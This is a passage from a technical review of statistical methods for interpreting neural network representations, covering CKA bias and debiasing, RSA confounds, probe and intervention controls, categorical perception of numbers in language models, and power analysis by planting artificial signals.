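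The choice of layer matters more, at least for some models. On the smallest dataset, the text part of the image model CLIP had a correlation of 0.527 in its static embeddings and 0.128 at the layer with the highest AMI. Static embeddings also have a weakness. A tokenizer may split an uncommon word into pieces, and before the first layer the vector of each piece cannot depend on the others. Llama's tokenizer splits each item into an average of 2.19 tokens, but *From Tokens to Thoughts* found no link between the number of tokens and its results.

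The similarity score is the most uncertain part. The main text describes it as the cosine between an item and its category's name, but the appendix captions describe it as the cosine between an item and the centre of its cluster. These can differ a lot. A robin could be close to the average bird but not to the word *bird*, which appears in different kinds of sentences. A cosine with the category's name also compares items along only one direction, so it can miss a typicality scale that runs along another.

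The captions also say that higher human scores mean less typical items. If so, a model with human-like typicality should have a negative correlation, and Word2Vec's 0.437 would mean that it tended to rank items in the opposite order from people. More likely, someone reversed the ratings before the analysis and the captions are out of date, but the paper does not settle this. The sign makes little difference for correlations near zero.

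Pooling categories could weaken the correlations further. The paper gives one correlation for each dataset of 8 to 18 categories. Suppose the correlation is 0.40 within every category, but half of the variance in the cosines comes from differences between categories, perhaps because some category names are closer to every word. If average typicality is the same in all categories, the correlation over the whole dataset is 0.40 × √0.5, or about 0.28.

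Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, avoided this by calculating a separate correlation for each category. They also replaced the cosine with a score based on sparse autoencoders, small networks that turn an activation vector into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The score is the number of features active for both words divided by the number active for at least one.

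In the main model, Gemma 3 270M, the correlations with human typicality were near zero for most categories. The features were also no better than ordinary embeddings at recovering the categories, and their highest AMI was lower. The clustering used k-medoids, which needs only the distances between items, instead of k-means. The new similarities agreed more closely with the model's cosine similarities than with human judgments.

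Pooling across categories cannot explain these null results, but the score also ignores how strongly each feature is active. If *robin* activates a bird feature strongly and *penguin* activates it weakly, both count as having it, even though typicality is a difference in degree. The 2024 study by Lampinen and colleagues suggests a further problem. Sparse autoencoders are trained to minimise squared reconstruction error, which favours high-variance features, so they may miss a typicality scale that accounts for little of the variance.

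Bolik and colleagues also found that adding an adjective can switch off features that were active for the noun alone, even when the adjective doesn't change what kind of thing the noun names. For example, the model's active features for *shovel* change when *yellow* comes before it. Low overlap between two sets of features therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the words differ much in meaning.

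Neither study trained a regression to predict human typicality ratings from the activations. Such a regression, fitted within categories and tested on held-out items at several layers, would show whether typicality can be decoded. For now, there is fairly good evidence that a word's similarity to its category's name does not follow human typicality in most current language models, but much weaker evidence about whether the models represent typicality at all.

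### Who did what to whom

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, applied both similarity measures and classifiers to the same sentences. They made two variants of each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author". One variant was passive ("The author was saved by the lawyer"), which changes the syntax but keeps the roles. The other reversed the roles within the same syntax ("The author saved the lawyer").

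For GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the comparison used the activations at the full stop that ends each sentence. For BERT, it used those at a special token at the start of the input, which can draw on the whole sentence. All four models had been trained only to predict words, with no later training on human feedback. In all four, the original sentence was more similar to the swapped version than to the passive one, whereas people who rated the same pairs judged the passive version to be more similar.

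Syntax therefore affects the cosine more than roles do, but roles could still have some effect. To test this, Denning and colleagues ran a second experiment with 12 constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man", each with a second version that reversed the roles. In BERT, whenever two sentences had different constructions, pairs with the same roles were no more similar than pairs with opposite roles. In the other three models, having the same roles made sentences more similar if their constructions differed in one respect, but not if they differed in two or three.

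They then trained linear classifiers on the hidden units to predict whether two sentences had the same roles. They tested the classifiers on two constructions missing from the training data, so that the classifiers could not succeed just by learning particular constructions. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, against 50% for guessing. In the best layer, which was in GPT-2, accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the constructions.

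The classifier's task may be part of the problem. If r is +1 when the man is the agent and −1 when the woman is, two sentences have the same roles when r₁r₂ = 1. This product is as hard for a linear classifier as the colour of an Othello disc. The classifiers received the difference between the two activation vectors. Even if the activations encoded r perfectly, r₁ − r₂ would be 0 for the same roles and either 2 or −2 for opposite roles, and no single cutoff separates 0 from both.

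If every pair listed its two constructions in the same order, a linear classifier could get at most 75% of test pairs right. Some results were far above that, so the order of the sentences probably helped in some way. But low accuracy on this task is not good evidence that the roles are missing. A classifier that predicts the agent from a single sentence would be easier to interpret, though it would need many sentences about the same two people.

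Denning and colleagues did find the roles in BERT's attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on every other token. They trained the same kind of classifier on each head's attention weights between the main words of the sentence. Several heads did well, and the best, in layer 11, reached 79% accuracy, which hardly depended on how much the syntax of the two sentences differed. In most constructions, this head's attention weight from the verb to the agent was higher than from the verb to the patient (the person the action affects), wherever the two appeared in the sentence.

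They could test heads only in BERT because the method needs attention in both directions, and in the other models a token can attend only to earlier tokens. They also did not change the heads' attention to see whether BERT's predictions depend on it. Still, at least in BERT, a researcher who looked only at the similarity between whole sentences would have missed information about roles that the model computes.

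## When similarity measures report structure that is not there

A graded score can also be too high. Linear CKA is not corrected for chance, so it can average about 0.91 for unrelated networks with 1,000 neurons each when computed on only 100 items. RSA avoids this problem, but both measures can pick up structure that comes from the inputs or from a property other than the one the researcher intended to measure. When a graded score contradicts a null result from clustering, the graded score may therefore be misleading.

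### The chance value of CKA

Suppose X and Y hold the activations of two unrelated networks on the same n items. Each network has p neurons, and every entry is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The numerator of linear CKA is a sum of p² terms, one for each pairing of a neuron in X with a neuron in Y. Each term is the square of a sum of n random products and averages n, so the numerator averages p²n.

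The denominator pairs neurons from the same network. The p pairings of a neuron with itself are each about n, or n² when squared. The other pairings, roughly p² of them, again have an average square of n. So

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{p^2n}{pn^2+p^2n}=\frac{1}{1+n/p}$$

With 1,000 neurons, this gives 0.91 for 100 items and 0.09 for 10,000 items.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a formula for the chance value of CKA that also covers networks of different widths. The result is almost exactly the geometric mean of the two networks' values of 1/(1 + n/p). A column of labels has a p of 1, so with 100 items, the chance value for labels and a layer of 1,000 neurons is 0.09. A CKA of 0.09 in that case would be no evidence that the layer represents the labels.

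Real neurons are correlated, which lowers the chance value. If λᵢ is the variance along principal component i, then p in the formula becomes (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which equals the number of neurons only if all the variances are equal. For a layer of 4,096 neurons with most of its variance in a few directions, p might be 20. With 1,000 items, two such layers would have a chance value of 0.02.

The inflation also affects networks that really are similar. Suppose each neuron in X has a correlation of 0.5 with its counterpart in Y and is unrelated to the others. With unlimited items the CKA would be 0.25. With 1,000 neurons and fewer items it is higher:

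| Items | CKA, unrelated networks | CKA, true value 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The correction that turns the Rand index into the ARI gives 0.25 in every row (before rounding). Gröger and colleagues tried a correction of this form on simulated data, and it removed the inflation.

### Removing the diagonal

The inflation comes from the diagonals of the item-by-item tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Each diagonal entry is an item's similarity to itself, which is about p, while the other entries average zero. The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two tables. The diagonal contributes about np² to this sum, and the other entries contribute zero on average. The expected numerator therefore reflects only each item's similarity to itself, which is present in any network.

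Debiased CKA sets the diagonal to zero. Ordinary centring would put other values back there, so the debiased version centres each table A with

$$\tilde A_{ij}=a_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}a_{il}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k}a_{kj}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l}a_{kl}\qquad(i\neq j)$$

and keeps the diagonal at zero. Every row then sums to zero. For unrelated networks the score is close to zero on average, and it can be negative.

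Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same images. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the real fMRI data than for the same data with the images shuffled, and for MEG, another kind of brain recording, the two scores were equal. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and random numbers, slightly positive for the real fMRI data, and zero for MEG. Only the debiased version recovered the known pattern that early visual areas resemble early network layers.

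RSA leaves out the diagonal and, because it is a correlation, subtracts the average of the remaining entries. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, RSA's chance value stayed near zero at every width.

### Are models converging on one representation?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from images and others from text. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rise with the models' scale.

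Gröger and colleagues identified two other reasons the scores rise. Larger models are wider, which raises the chance value of CKA. They also tend to be deeper. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models should match, so researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 pairs, while two with 60 layers each have 3,600, and the highest of 3,600 chance scores is usually higher than the highest of 900.

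Their calibration handles both problems by shuffling the texts and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, a few hundred times. If τ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\Big(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\Big)$$

Every layer must get the same shuffle. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still inflates the result.

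They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. The table shows how strongly each similarity score correlated with the capability of the language model. (The Procrustes values come from a smaller set of 48 pairs.)

| | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
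| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The last measure finds the 10 nearest neighbours of each item in both models and takes the fraction that the two models share. Its chance value is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, whatever the width. Debiased CKA still rose with capability before calibration because debiasing doesn't correct for the search over layers.

The reanalysis is good evidence against much of the reported convergence in overall geometry, though correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are not zero. The growth of global similarity with capability mostly disappeared, but all 204 pairs of vision and language models were still significantly similar at p < 0.05 on both global and local measures.

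The networks also seem to agree on which items are close, but not on how close they are. Gröger and colleagues tested this with a version of CKA that counts only very small distances. Its raw scores were near 1, but after calibration they were about 0, and most were not significant. The diagonal probably explains the high raw scores here too. If the measure counts only very small distances, each item is similar to itself and almost nothing else, so the tables for any two networks look nearly the same.

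### What untrained networks already score

Shuffling tests whether two networks have anything in common. But networks that process the same images share at least that input, and similar images tend to produce similar activations in early layers even when the weights are random.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared the first layers of two image networks after adding large random changes to their weights. The CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 for two properly trained networks, one fine-tuned from the other. This example used just 20 images, so the score expected by chance may account for part of both results.

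Their correction starts with the similarities K⁰ between the raw images. For each network, it finds the multiple of K⁰ that best fits the network's own table K and subtracts it:

$$K'=K-\hat\alpha K^0$$

CKA then compares what remains. The random pair's score dropped to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72. On the larger CIFAR-10 test set, they checked whether networks trained on two different image collections were more similar than random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA identified 0% or 28% of the trained pairs as more similar, depending on how they made the random networks, while the corrected version identified all of them. Neither version identified any in the last two blocks.

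An untrained network can serve as a control for RSA, as it does for probes. *Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi, 2020) used both probes and RSA to look for phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, in trained and untrained versions of three speech models. Most scores for the untrained models were well above zero, and some were close to the trained models' scores.

The methods also gave different results on how much training mattered. For activations averaged over a whole utterance, probes and RSA both clearly separated trained from untrained models. For activations at single moments, RSA scores were low for trained and untrained models alike, and the probe showed only a small difference between them in the two recurrent models. Chrupała and colleagues point out that if they had used only this probe, they would have concluded that training hardly affects how recurrent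 models encode phonemes.

Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, provide a more recent comparison. They measured the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract for the vowels of 15 languages, which gives a distance between every two vowels without using any of the models under test. They then used RSA to compare these distances with those in 27 representations:

| | Median RSA |
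|---|---|
| Pre-trained speech and audio models | 0.90 |
| Spectral features, without learning | 0.85 |
| Networks with random weights | 0.50 |
| Model trained on images | 0.33 |

Untrained networks reached an RSA of 0.50, which on its own might look like decent evidence that a network has learned about vowels. The trained score of 0.90 is far higher, but it is only 0.05 above the score for simple spectral features, so most of the vowel geometry is already easy to read from the sound. With linear CKA, the untrained networks scored 0.67.

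Even the advantage of 0.05 depends on the analysis. Deep models have many layers and spectral features have only one, and Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that picking the best layer accounts for 46% of the reported margin. The choice of vowels matters more, since the margins from two random sets of five English vowel categories differed by 0.146 on average. Merging 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by only 0.03, so coarse categories can make a poor representation look better than it is.

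### A real correlation with the wrong name

A score can be far above chance, and above the untrained baseline, and still reflect something other than the labels. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model organises sentences by topic. The hypothesis matrix H marks which sentences differ in topic, and D holds the distances between activations. Sentences on the same topic also share words, so let C hold the differences in wording. The partial correlation between D and H, controlling for C, is

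$$r_{DH\cdot C}=\frac{r_{DH}-r_{DC}\,r_{HC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{DC}^2)(1-r_{HC}^2)}}$$

If D has a correlation of 0.30 with topic and 0.60 with wording, and topic and wording have a correlation of 0.50, then the partial correlation between D and topic, controlling for wording, is 0. The 0.30 correlation is real, but wording explains all of it. A permutation test would not reveal this, because shuffling the topics also breaks their connection with the wording.

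Probes have the same weakness. *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (2024) recommends an additional baseline for tests of whether speech models capture a speaker's intent. The baseline uses the identity of the words but no information about their meaning. If it does as well as the speech model, the test cannot show that the model represents meaning.

Prompt format can be an even stronger confound. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied function vectors, which sum the outputs of the few attention heads that most affect a model's answer when it infers a task from examples. For each of seven relations, such as antonyms and translation, they wrote open-ended questions in English and in another language, as well as multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average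 cosine of 0.90. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal if one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple choice.

If they had asked about antonyms only in multiple-choice questions and about translation only in open-ended ones, the vectors would have seemed to separate the two relations. They avoided this by using every relation in every format, which makes the relation and format matrices almost uncorrelated, and ran a separate RSA for each. When they chose attention heads by RSA with the relation matrix, the resulting vectors did group by relation, although vectors from the same question format still had an average cosine of 0.55.

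Such a balanced design isn't always possible with words. Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, asked 40 people to pick the odd one out from sets of three German nouns and converted the answers into distances between 40 nouns. RSA scores comparing these distances with five sets of word vectors ranged from 0.14 for GPT-2 to 0.53 for word2vec, and all were significant. But this agreement seems to depend largely on concreteness (how closely a word relates to the senses) rather than on meaning in general. It fell substantially when they removed from the vectors whatever a regression on concreteness could predict. Removing word frequency, length or spelling did not have this effect.

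Iaia and colleagues deliberately included very concrete and very abstract nouns, which may exaggerate the role of concreteness. GPT-2 also seems to be an exception, because its distances correlated only 0.06 with rated concreteness, so concreteness probably explains little of GPT-2's 0.14.

Researchers can control for several confounds at once by predicting D from several matrices in a multiple regression. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026), which compares language models with brain activity, includes matrices for an untrained model, the length of each stimulus and the experimental block. But if the measure of wording is noisy, the regression removes only part of the effect of wording. Controlling for every shared word also removes part of the effect of topic, because texts about the same topic have to share some vocabulary.

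### Checks before overturning a clustering null

Suppose k-means gives an ARI near zero, and RSA or CKA with the same labels is positive. The positive score cannot show that the clusters match the labels after all. It can show that the labels affect the distances between activations, provided that it passes these checks:

- Both scores come from the same activations, at the same layer and with the same pooling. Otherwise the difference may come from the vectors and not from the statistic.
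- The graded score is clearly above its average for shuffled labels. If the researcher chose the best layer, each shuffle has to repeat that choice.
- It is higher than the score of an untrained copy of the network, and of simple features of the input such as word counts. This matters most if the claim is that the network learned the structure.
- It survives controls for wording, length, prompt format and whatever else differs between the labels. Varying these independently of the labels is better than correcting for them afterwards.
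- It holds up on new items. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets and found that the CKA between two models can change considerably with the images, especially when it is in the middle of the range.

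## Choosing a statistic for a claim about model internals

Probes suit claims about what information can be decoded from a model's activations, distance measures suit claims about geometry, and clustering suits claims about discrete groups. None of them can show that the model uses the information, because that requires an intervention. The table covers six things a researcher may mean by "the model represents this label".

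| Claim | Statistic | Control | A positive result supports | A null supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is decodable | Probe accuracy or R² on held-out items | Shuffled labels; random labels that stay fixed for each word | This kind of probe can recover the label | This kind of probe recovers less than the smallest amount the test could detect |
| It organises the geometry | RSA or debiased CKA with a matrix built from the label | Shuffled items; matrices for wording, length and format | Distances between items follow the label | The label has little effect on distances, though a probe may still recover it |
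| It forms discrete groups | Density peaks, then ARI or AMI with the labels | Artificial data with a single group; planted groups | The items form separate groups that match the labels | No groups as distinct as the planted ones match the labels |
| It is graded within groups | RSA or regression inside each group | Shuffling within groups; reliability of the ratings | Items in the same group differ by degree | Degree has little effect inside the groups, or the ratings are too noisy |
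| Two networks share it | Debiased CKA, RSA or shared neighbours on the same items | Shuffled items, repeating any search over layers; untrained networks | The networks arrange these items similarly | They arrange them differently, though they may compute the same thing |
| The model uses it | Change in output after an intervention | Random changes of the same size | Changing these activations changes the output | This intervention has little effect, though another route may do the same work |

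The control has to fit the claim too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained linear probes on the language model BERT and on 100 copies of it with random weights. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. Sentiment can still be decoded from BERT. Random layers give different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews. The null result concerns the narrower claim that training made sentiment easier to decode than it already was from the words.

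A different control isolates what the layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model, add to its word vectors. It keeps the trained word vectors and randomises only the layers above them. A regression predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the word vectors alone with an R² of about 0.45. With random layers, R² fell to about 0.38 by the end of the network, significantly lower than with the trained layers.

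Claims about the similarity of two networks depend on the scale of the comparison. Two networks may both separate animals from tools but differ in which animals they represent as similar. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) points out that ordinary RSA over all pairs does not distinguish similarity between broad categories from similarity within them, and proposes a neighbourhood-weighted version that does.

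### Why use requires an intervention

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a probe for part of speech may pick up word frequency instead. Even if a probe decodes the right property, later layers may not use it.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether relations between a concept and its parent category could be decoded from four models, and whether the models used them. Decoding accuracy ranged from about 0.5 to 0.9. The score for how well the same directions controlled the models' word predictions was between 0.35 and 0.7 in most settings. Qwen3 14B often had reasonable accuracy but a low control score.

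To test whether a model uses a direction found by a probe, researchers can remove the direction from the activations and measure how much worse the model does, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. They can also swap activations between inputs. David and Fomin found the imposed order of weekdays with RSA, then replaced one day's activation with another's. Their two largest models then tended to answer with the day that follows the substitute in the imposed order. This result is much stronger evidence that the models use the order than the RSA score is.

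Interventions need controls as well. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, reports that pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations along a harmfulness direction flipped 23% of its replies between compliance and refusal in an initial test. A later test included 20 random directions of the same size as controls. In that test, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies, while some random directions flipped more than half.

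A null result from an intervention can also mislead. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a network copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Deleting A by setting it to 0 never changes the output, because B still carries X. A researcher who tried only this would conclude that the network does not use A. But when X is 0, setting A to 1, the value it has when X is 1, changes the output from 0 to 1. Swapping in a value from another input can reveal a use that deletion misses.

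The measured output also needs room to change. Reblitz-Richardson patched Llama on prompts it already refused 83% to 100% of the time, and the effect on refusal was erratic. The same patch consistently changed the model's moral judgments, so the patch was working.

### Testing categories against a continuum

Categories and continua often predict similar distances. Items in different categories also tend to lie further apart on the underlying scale, so an RSA with either matrix alone can be positive for the wrong reason. A better test enters both matrices in one regression:

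$$D_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_1C_{ij}+\beta_2B_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

D contains the distances between activations, and C contains the differences on the scale. B is 1 if two items belong to different categories and 0 otherwise. The weight β₂ is the extra distance associated with crossing the category boundary.

The four temperature words, with activations of 0, 2, 3 and 5, fit this model exactly, with D = 2C − B. The hot/cold matrix B alone has a positive correlation of 0.38 with the distances, but its weight in the joint model is −1 because *cool* and *warm* are closer together than the scale predicts. If the activations were 0, 1, 4 and 5, the fit would be D = C + 2B, and the positive weight on B would reflect a real jump between the cold words and the hot words.

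A positive β₁ can come entirely from pairs in different categories, so the next step is to correlate D with C only among pairs in the same category. If that correlation is also positive, the representation is graded within the categories. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) similarly recomputes RSA within semantic categories and within bands of word frequency, for a vocabulary of 5,000 words.

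A positive β₂ does not prove there is a gap, because activations that change smoothly but quickly near the boundary would also make β₂ positive. It helps to move the boundary to other points on the scale and check whether β₂ is largest at the real one. Significance tests should shuffle whole items instead of pairs, because every item appears in many pairs.

### The jump between 9 and 10

In psychology, categorical perception means that people tell two stimuli apart more easily when a category boundary lies between them. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, looked for a similar effect at the points where numbers gain a digit. The study covered five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters and the base version of one of them, Llama 3 8B.

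Cacioli put the numbers from 4 to 20 into four sentences, such as "Approximately 12 cases were observed", averaged the activations for each number and computed cosine distances between the averages. Cacioli then compared how well five matrices predicted these distances. The main comparison was between a matrix of differences in logarithms (the continuum) and one that added 1 to the difference for pairs on opposite sides of 10 (the continuum with a jump). The other three matrices multiplied the distances across the boundary instead of adding to them, used only the categories, or used the plain difference between the numbers.

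The matrix with the jump fitted better than the continuum matrix in every layer of the preselected range, in all six models. The average gain in rank correlation was only 0.023 to 0.087, but it could hardly have been large because the two matrices are so similar. Their ordinary correlation for these 17 numbers is 0.90, so even activations that followed the jump matrix perfectly would correlate with it only 0.10 more strongly than with the continuum matrix.

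In the joint regression, crossing the boundary explained an extra 5% to 27% of the variance in distances, depending on the model. The p-values from the F-tests are too small because the tests treat 136 pairs as independent, although the pairs come from only 17 numbers. Comparing step lengths is simpler and more convincing. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.42 to 2.29 times as long as the average step between other neighbouring numbers, while the same ratio at 15 was 0.92 to 1.07.

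The continuum alone reached rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.93 at its best layers. The numbers therefore follow a graded scale with a jump in it, rather than simply being sorted into "one digit" and "two digits".

Cacioli found no such jump at 15, or between hot and cold temperatures, where the continuum fitted better on average in every model. These nulls are weaker than they look because the competing matrix assumed a jump of exactly 1. Suppose the real jump is b and the matrix assumes λ. If s_C and s_J are the standard deviations of the entries in the continuum and jump matrices, the jump matrix has the higher ordinary correlation only if

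$$b>\lambda\,\frac{s_C}{s_C+s_J}$$

For the numbers from 4 to 20, this threshold is 0.39/(0.39 + 0.83), or 0.32, roughly the logarithmic distance between 10 and 14. If the jump is smaller than that, the comparison would favor the continuum even though the jump exists. The threshold for rank correlations would differ somewhat. The regression is the better test for a small jump because it estimates the jump's size instead of assuming one. The temperatures also ran from −20 to 100 °C, so minus signs and changes in the number of digits may have obscured an effect of hot and cold.

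At the boundary between 99 and 100, the gains were much larger, from 0.162 to 0.476. Cacioli attributes this to a larger change in the format of the numbers. That may be part of the reason, but the gains at the two boundaries are hard to compare because the numbers cover different ranges on a log scale. The numbers around 100 ran from 70 to 130, so their logarithms differ by at most 0.62, which is less than the assumed jump of 1. At the other boundary, the logarithms of 4 and 20 differ by 1.61.

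The jump probably comes from how the numbers are written. Four of the models use more tokens for 10 than for 9. Llama uses one token for each and still has the jump, so the jump does not require extra tokens. When Cacioli asked the models to sort numbers by number of digits, only Gemma and Qwen placed the boundary at or near 10.

Cacioli then tested in Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the category direction affects the model's confidence about which of two numbers is larger. The intervention pushed activations along the direction of a probe for "below 10" against "10 or more", or along random directions of the same size:

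| Layer | Change in confidence, category direction | Change in confidence, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The geometry was clearest from the middle layers onwards, where interventions had little effect, so the layer with the best RSA score would have been a poor place to intervene.

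The contrast may be exaggerated. Cacioli set the size of each push by the length of the probe's weight vector. Activations usually grow with depth, and a probe needs smaller weights when activations are larger, so the later pushes were probably smaller both absolutely and relative to the activations. Reblitz-Richardson describes a similar problem in their own earlier paper, where correcting for the scale of the activations reduced a 7- to 15-fold difference in fragility between late and early layers to about twofold. The category direction was 70 times as effective as random directions at layer 5, 11 times at layer 16 and 34 times at layer 23. The effect still seems strongest early on, but the evidence covers only one model.

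### Meaning before labels in toy languages

The answer can also change during training. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small language models on invented languages in which they knew exactly what each input shared with the others. In the simplest language, each input has an ID number, a shade and a type of shape, such as "768 dark-red small-circle", and the model has to predict the colour and shape, here "red circle". There are 800 inputs and eight labels, one for each combination of two colours and four shapes.

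The theory of neural collapse predicts that long training on such labels pulls inputs with the same label together and pushes all labels equally far apart. A red circle would end up no closer to a red square than to a blue star. Zhao and colleagues compared the last layer with two matrices throughout training. The meaning matrix counts shared attributes, so it contains 2 for two red circles, 1 for a red circle and a red square, and 0 for a red circle and a blue star. The label matrix contains 1 for two inputs with the same label and 0 otherwise.

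Correlation with the meaning matrix rose early, almost to 1 in some models, and then fell, while correlation with the label matrix kept growing, especially in larger models. By the end of training, the larger models' activations had moved close to the arrangement the theory predicts.

The two matrices overlap here as well. One pair of inputs in eight shares both attributes, half share exactly one and three in eight share neither, so the correlation between the matrices is 0.71. A fully collapsed network, in which nothing but the label affects the distances, would still score 0.71 on meaning. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the RSA using only pairs with different labels:

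$$\rho_{\text{diff}}=\mathrm{corr}\big(G_{ij},M_{ij}\big)\quad\text{over pairs with } y_i\neq y_j$$

where G holds the similarities between activations, M is the meaning matrix and y is the label. This score also rose early and fell later, so the early structure was more than inputs with the same label lying together.

K-means would probably have missed the network's collapse, which changes only the distances between groups of activations. The activations already form eight tight groups when the meaning matrix fits almost perfectly, and they still do after the collapse. With eight clusters, the adjusted Rand index would be close to 1 in both cases, and a linear probe for the labels could be perfect throughout.

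Zhao and colleagues also measured how tight the groups are by dividing the spread within each colour or shape by the spread between them. They did not use this as their main measure because networks with few neurons squeeze all activations into a small space, so the groups can look tight even if the network does not organise activations by colour or shape.

Two more complex languages showed a similar pattern. In one, the classes of the subject and verb determine which objects can follow. In the other, the relevant word depends on a tree structure marked by brackets, and the grouping by meaning remained faintly visible at the end. In the colour and shape language, earlier layers could also keep the structure after the last layer had lost it. A null result at the last layer of a finished network is therefore weak evidence about its other layers or its earlier training.

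Large language models may never reach the collapsed stage, because they usually train on most of their text only once or a few times. The toy models trained on the same examples 10,000 times.

### When to prefer groups

If the claim is that activations fall into separate groups, graded statistics cannot replace a partition statistic. RSA with a category matrix can give a positive result when the activations form a continuum, as the temperature words show, and a probe can succeed without any gap between the classes.

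A high ARI from k-means isn't sufficient evidence of discrete groups either. Suppose activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the label is whether they exceed 0.5. K-means with two clusters splits them at 0.5 and gets an ARI of 1, and a linear probe is also perfect, even though there are no groups. Density-peak clustering would ideally find a single cluster and so get an ARI of zero, which is the correct result if the question is whether discrete groups exist. The joint regression would also give β₂ = 0.

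Partition statistics are also the natural choice when someone intends to use the groups. For example, a safety team might want to sort unusual responses into kinds without labelling them first, which a probe cannot do because it needs labels for training. An ARI or AMI on a labelled sample measures directly how well the sorting works. A low score means it works badly, even if a probe could do better with labels.

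A null result about groups needs evidence that the method could have found them. The simulations of cluster power showed that k-means and HDBSCAN detect only widely separated groups, so the groups planted to test the method have to be as far apart as the claim implies.

### Planting a signal before reporting a null

A formula for statistical power assumes a particular kind of noise, which real activations may not have. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) illustrates the risk with physiological recordings. An analysis of individual people gave a null result and passed its controls, but a later power calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. The paper recommends calculating power from the covariance of the actual measurements, because the required sample can differ tenfold from what a nominal effect size suggests.

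With activations, a researcher can do this by adding an artificial label to the real data:

$$x_i'=x_i+\tfrac{\delta}{2}\,\sigma_u\,s_i\,u$$

Here xᵢ is the real activation vector of item i, sᵢ is a random label of +1 or −1, u is a direction of length 1, and σ_u is the standard deviation of the activations along u. The means of the two artificial classes are then δ standard deviations apart, and nothing else about the activations changes.

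The full procedure has six steps:

1. Decide which effect would be large enough to matter, before looking at the results.
2. Plant differences of several sizes, with new random labels each time. Plant them before pooling, at the positions where the signal should occur.
3. Run every statistic with its permutation test, and record the smallest difference that each detects in 80% of trials.
4. Repeat this for several numbers of clusters, ways of pooling and directions u, with and without centring the vectors.
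5. Run the same analyses on the real labels.
6. Report the scores with their intervals, the smallest detectable differences and the effect that would have mattered.

The planted signal has to match the claim. A difference between two means suits a binary label that a linear probe could read. For typicality ratings, the shift should be proportional to the rating. For a claim about discrete groups, δ has to be large enough to leave a gap between them. Planting a linear signal can't show whether a test would detect a feature such as the colour of an Othello disc, which depends on the product of two variables.

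Steps 2 and 3 can show that a test is useless at a particular place. At one token position in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of a direction lies in a subspace built from moral content. Known moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, while 5% of random directions scored above 0.557, so a low score there could not show that a direction was unrelated to moral content.

The same check applies to preprocessing. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single dimension accounted for 59% of the variance in some activations, and standardising every dimension made the test usable again. Reblitz-Richardson warns that standardising can also flatten real structure.

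### An invented example

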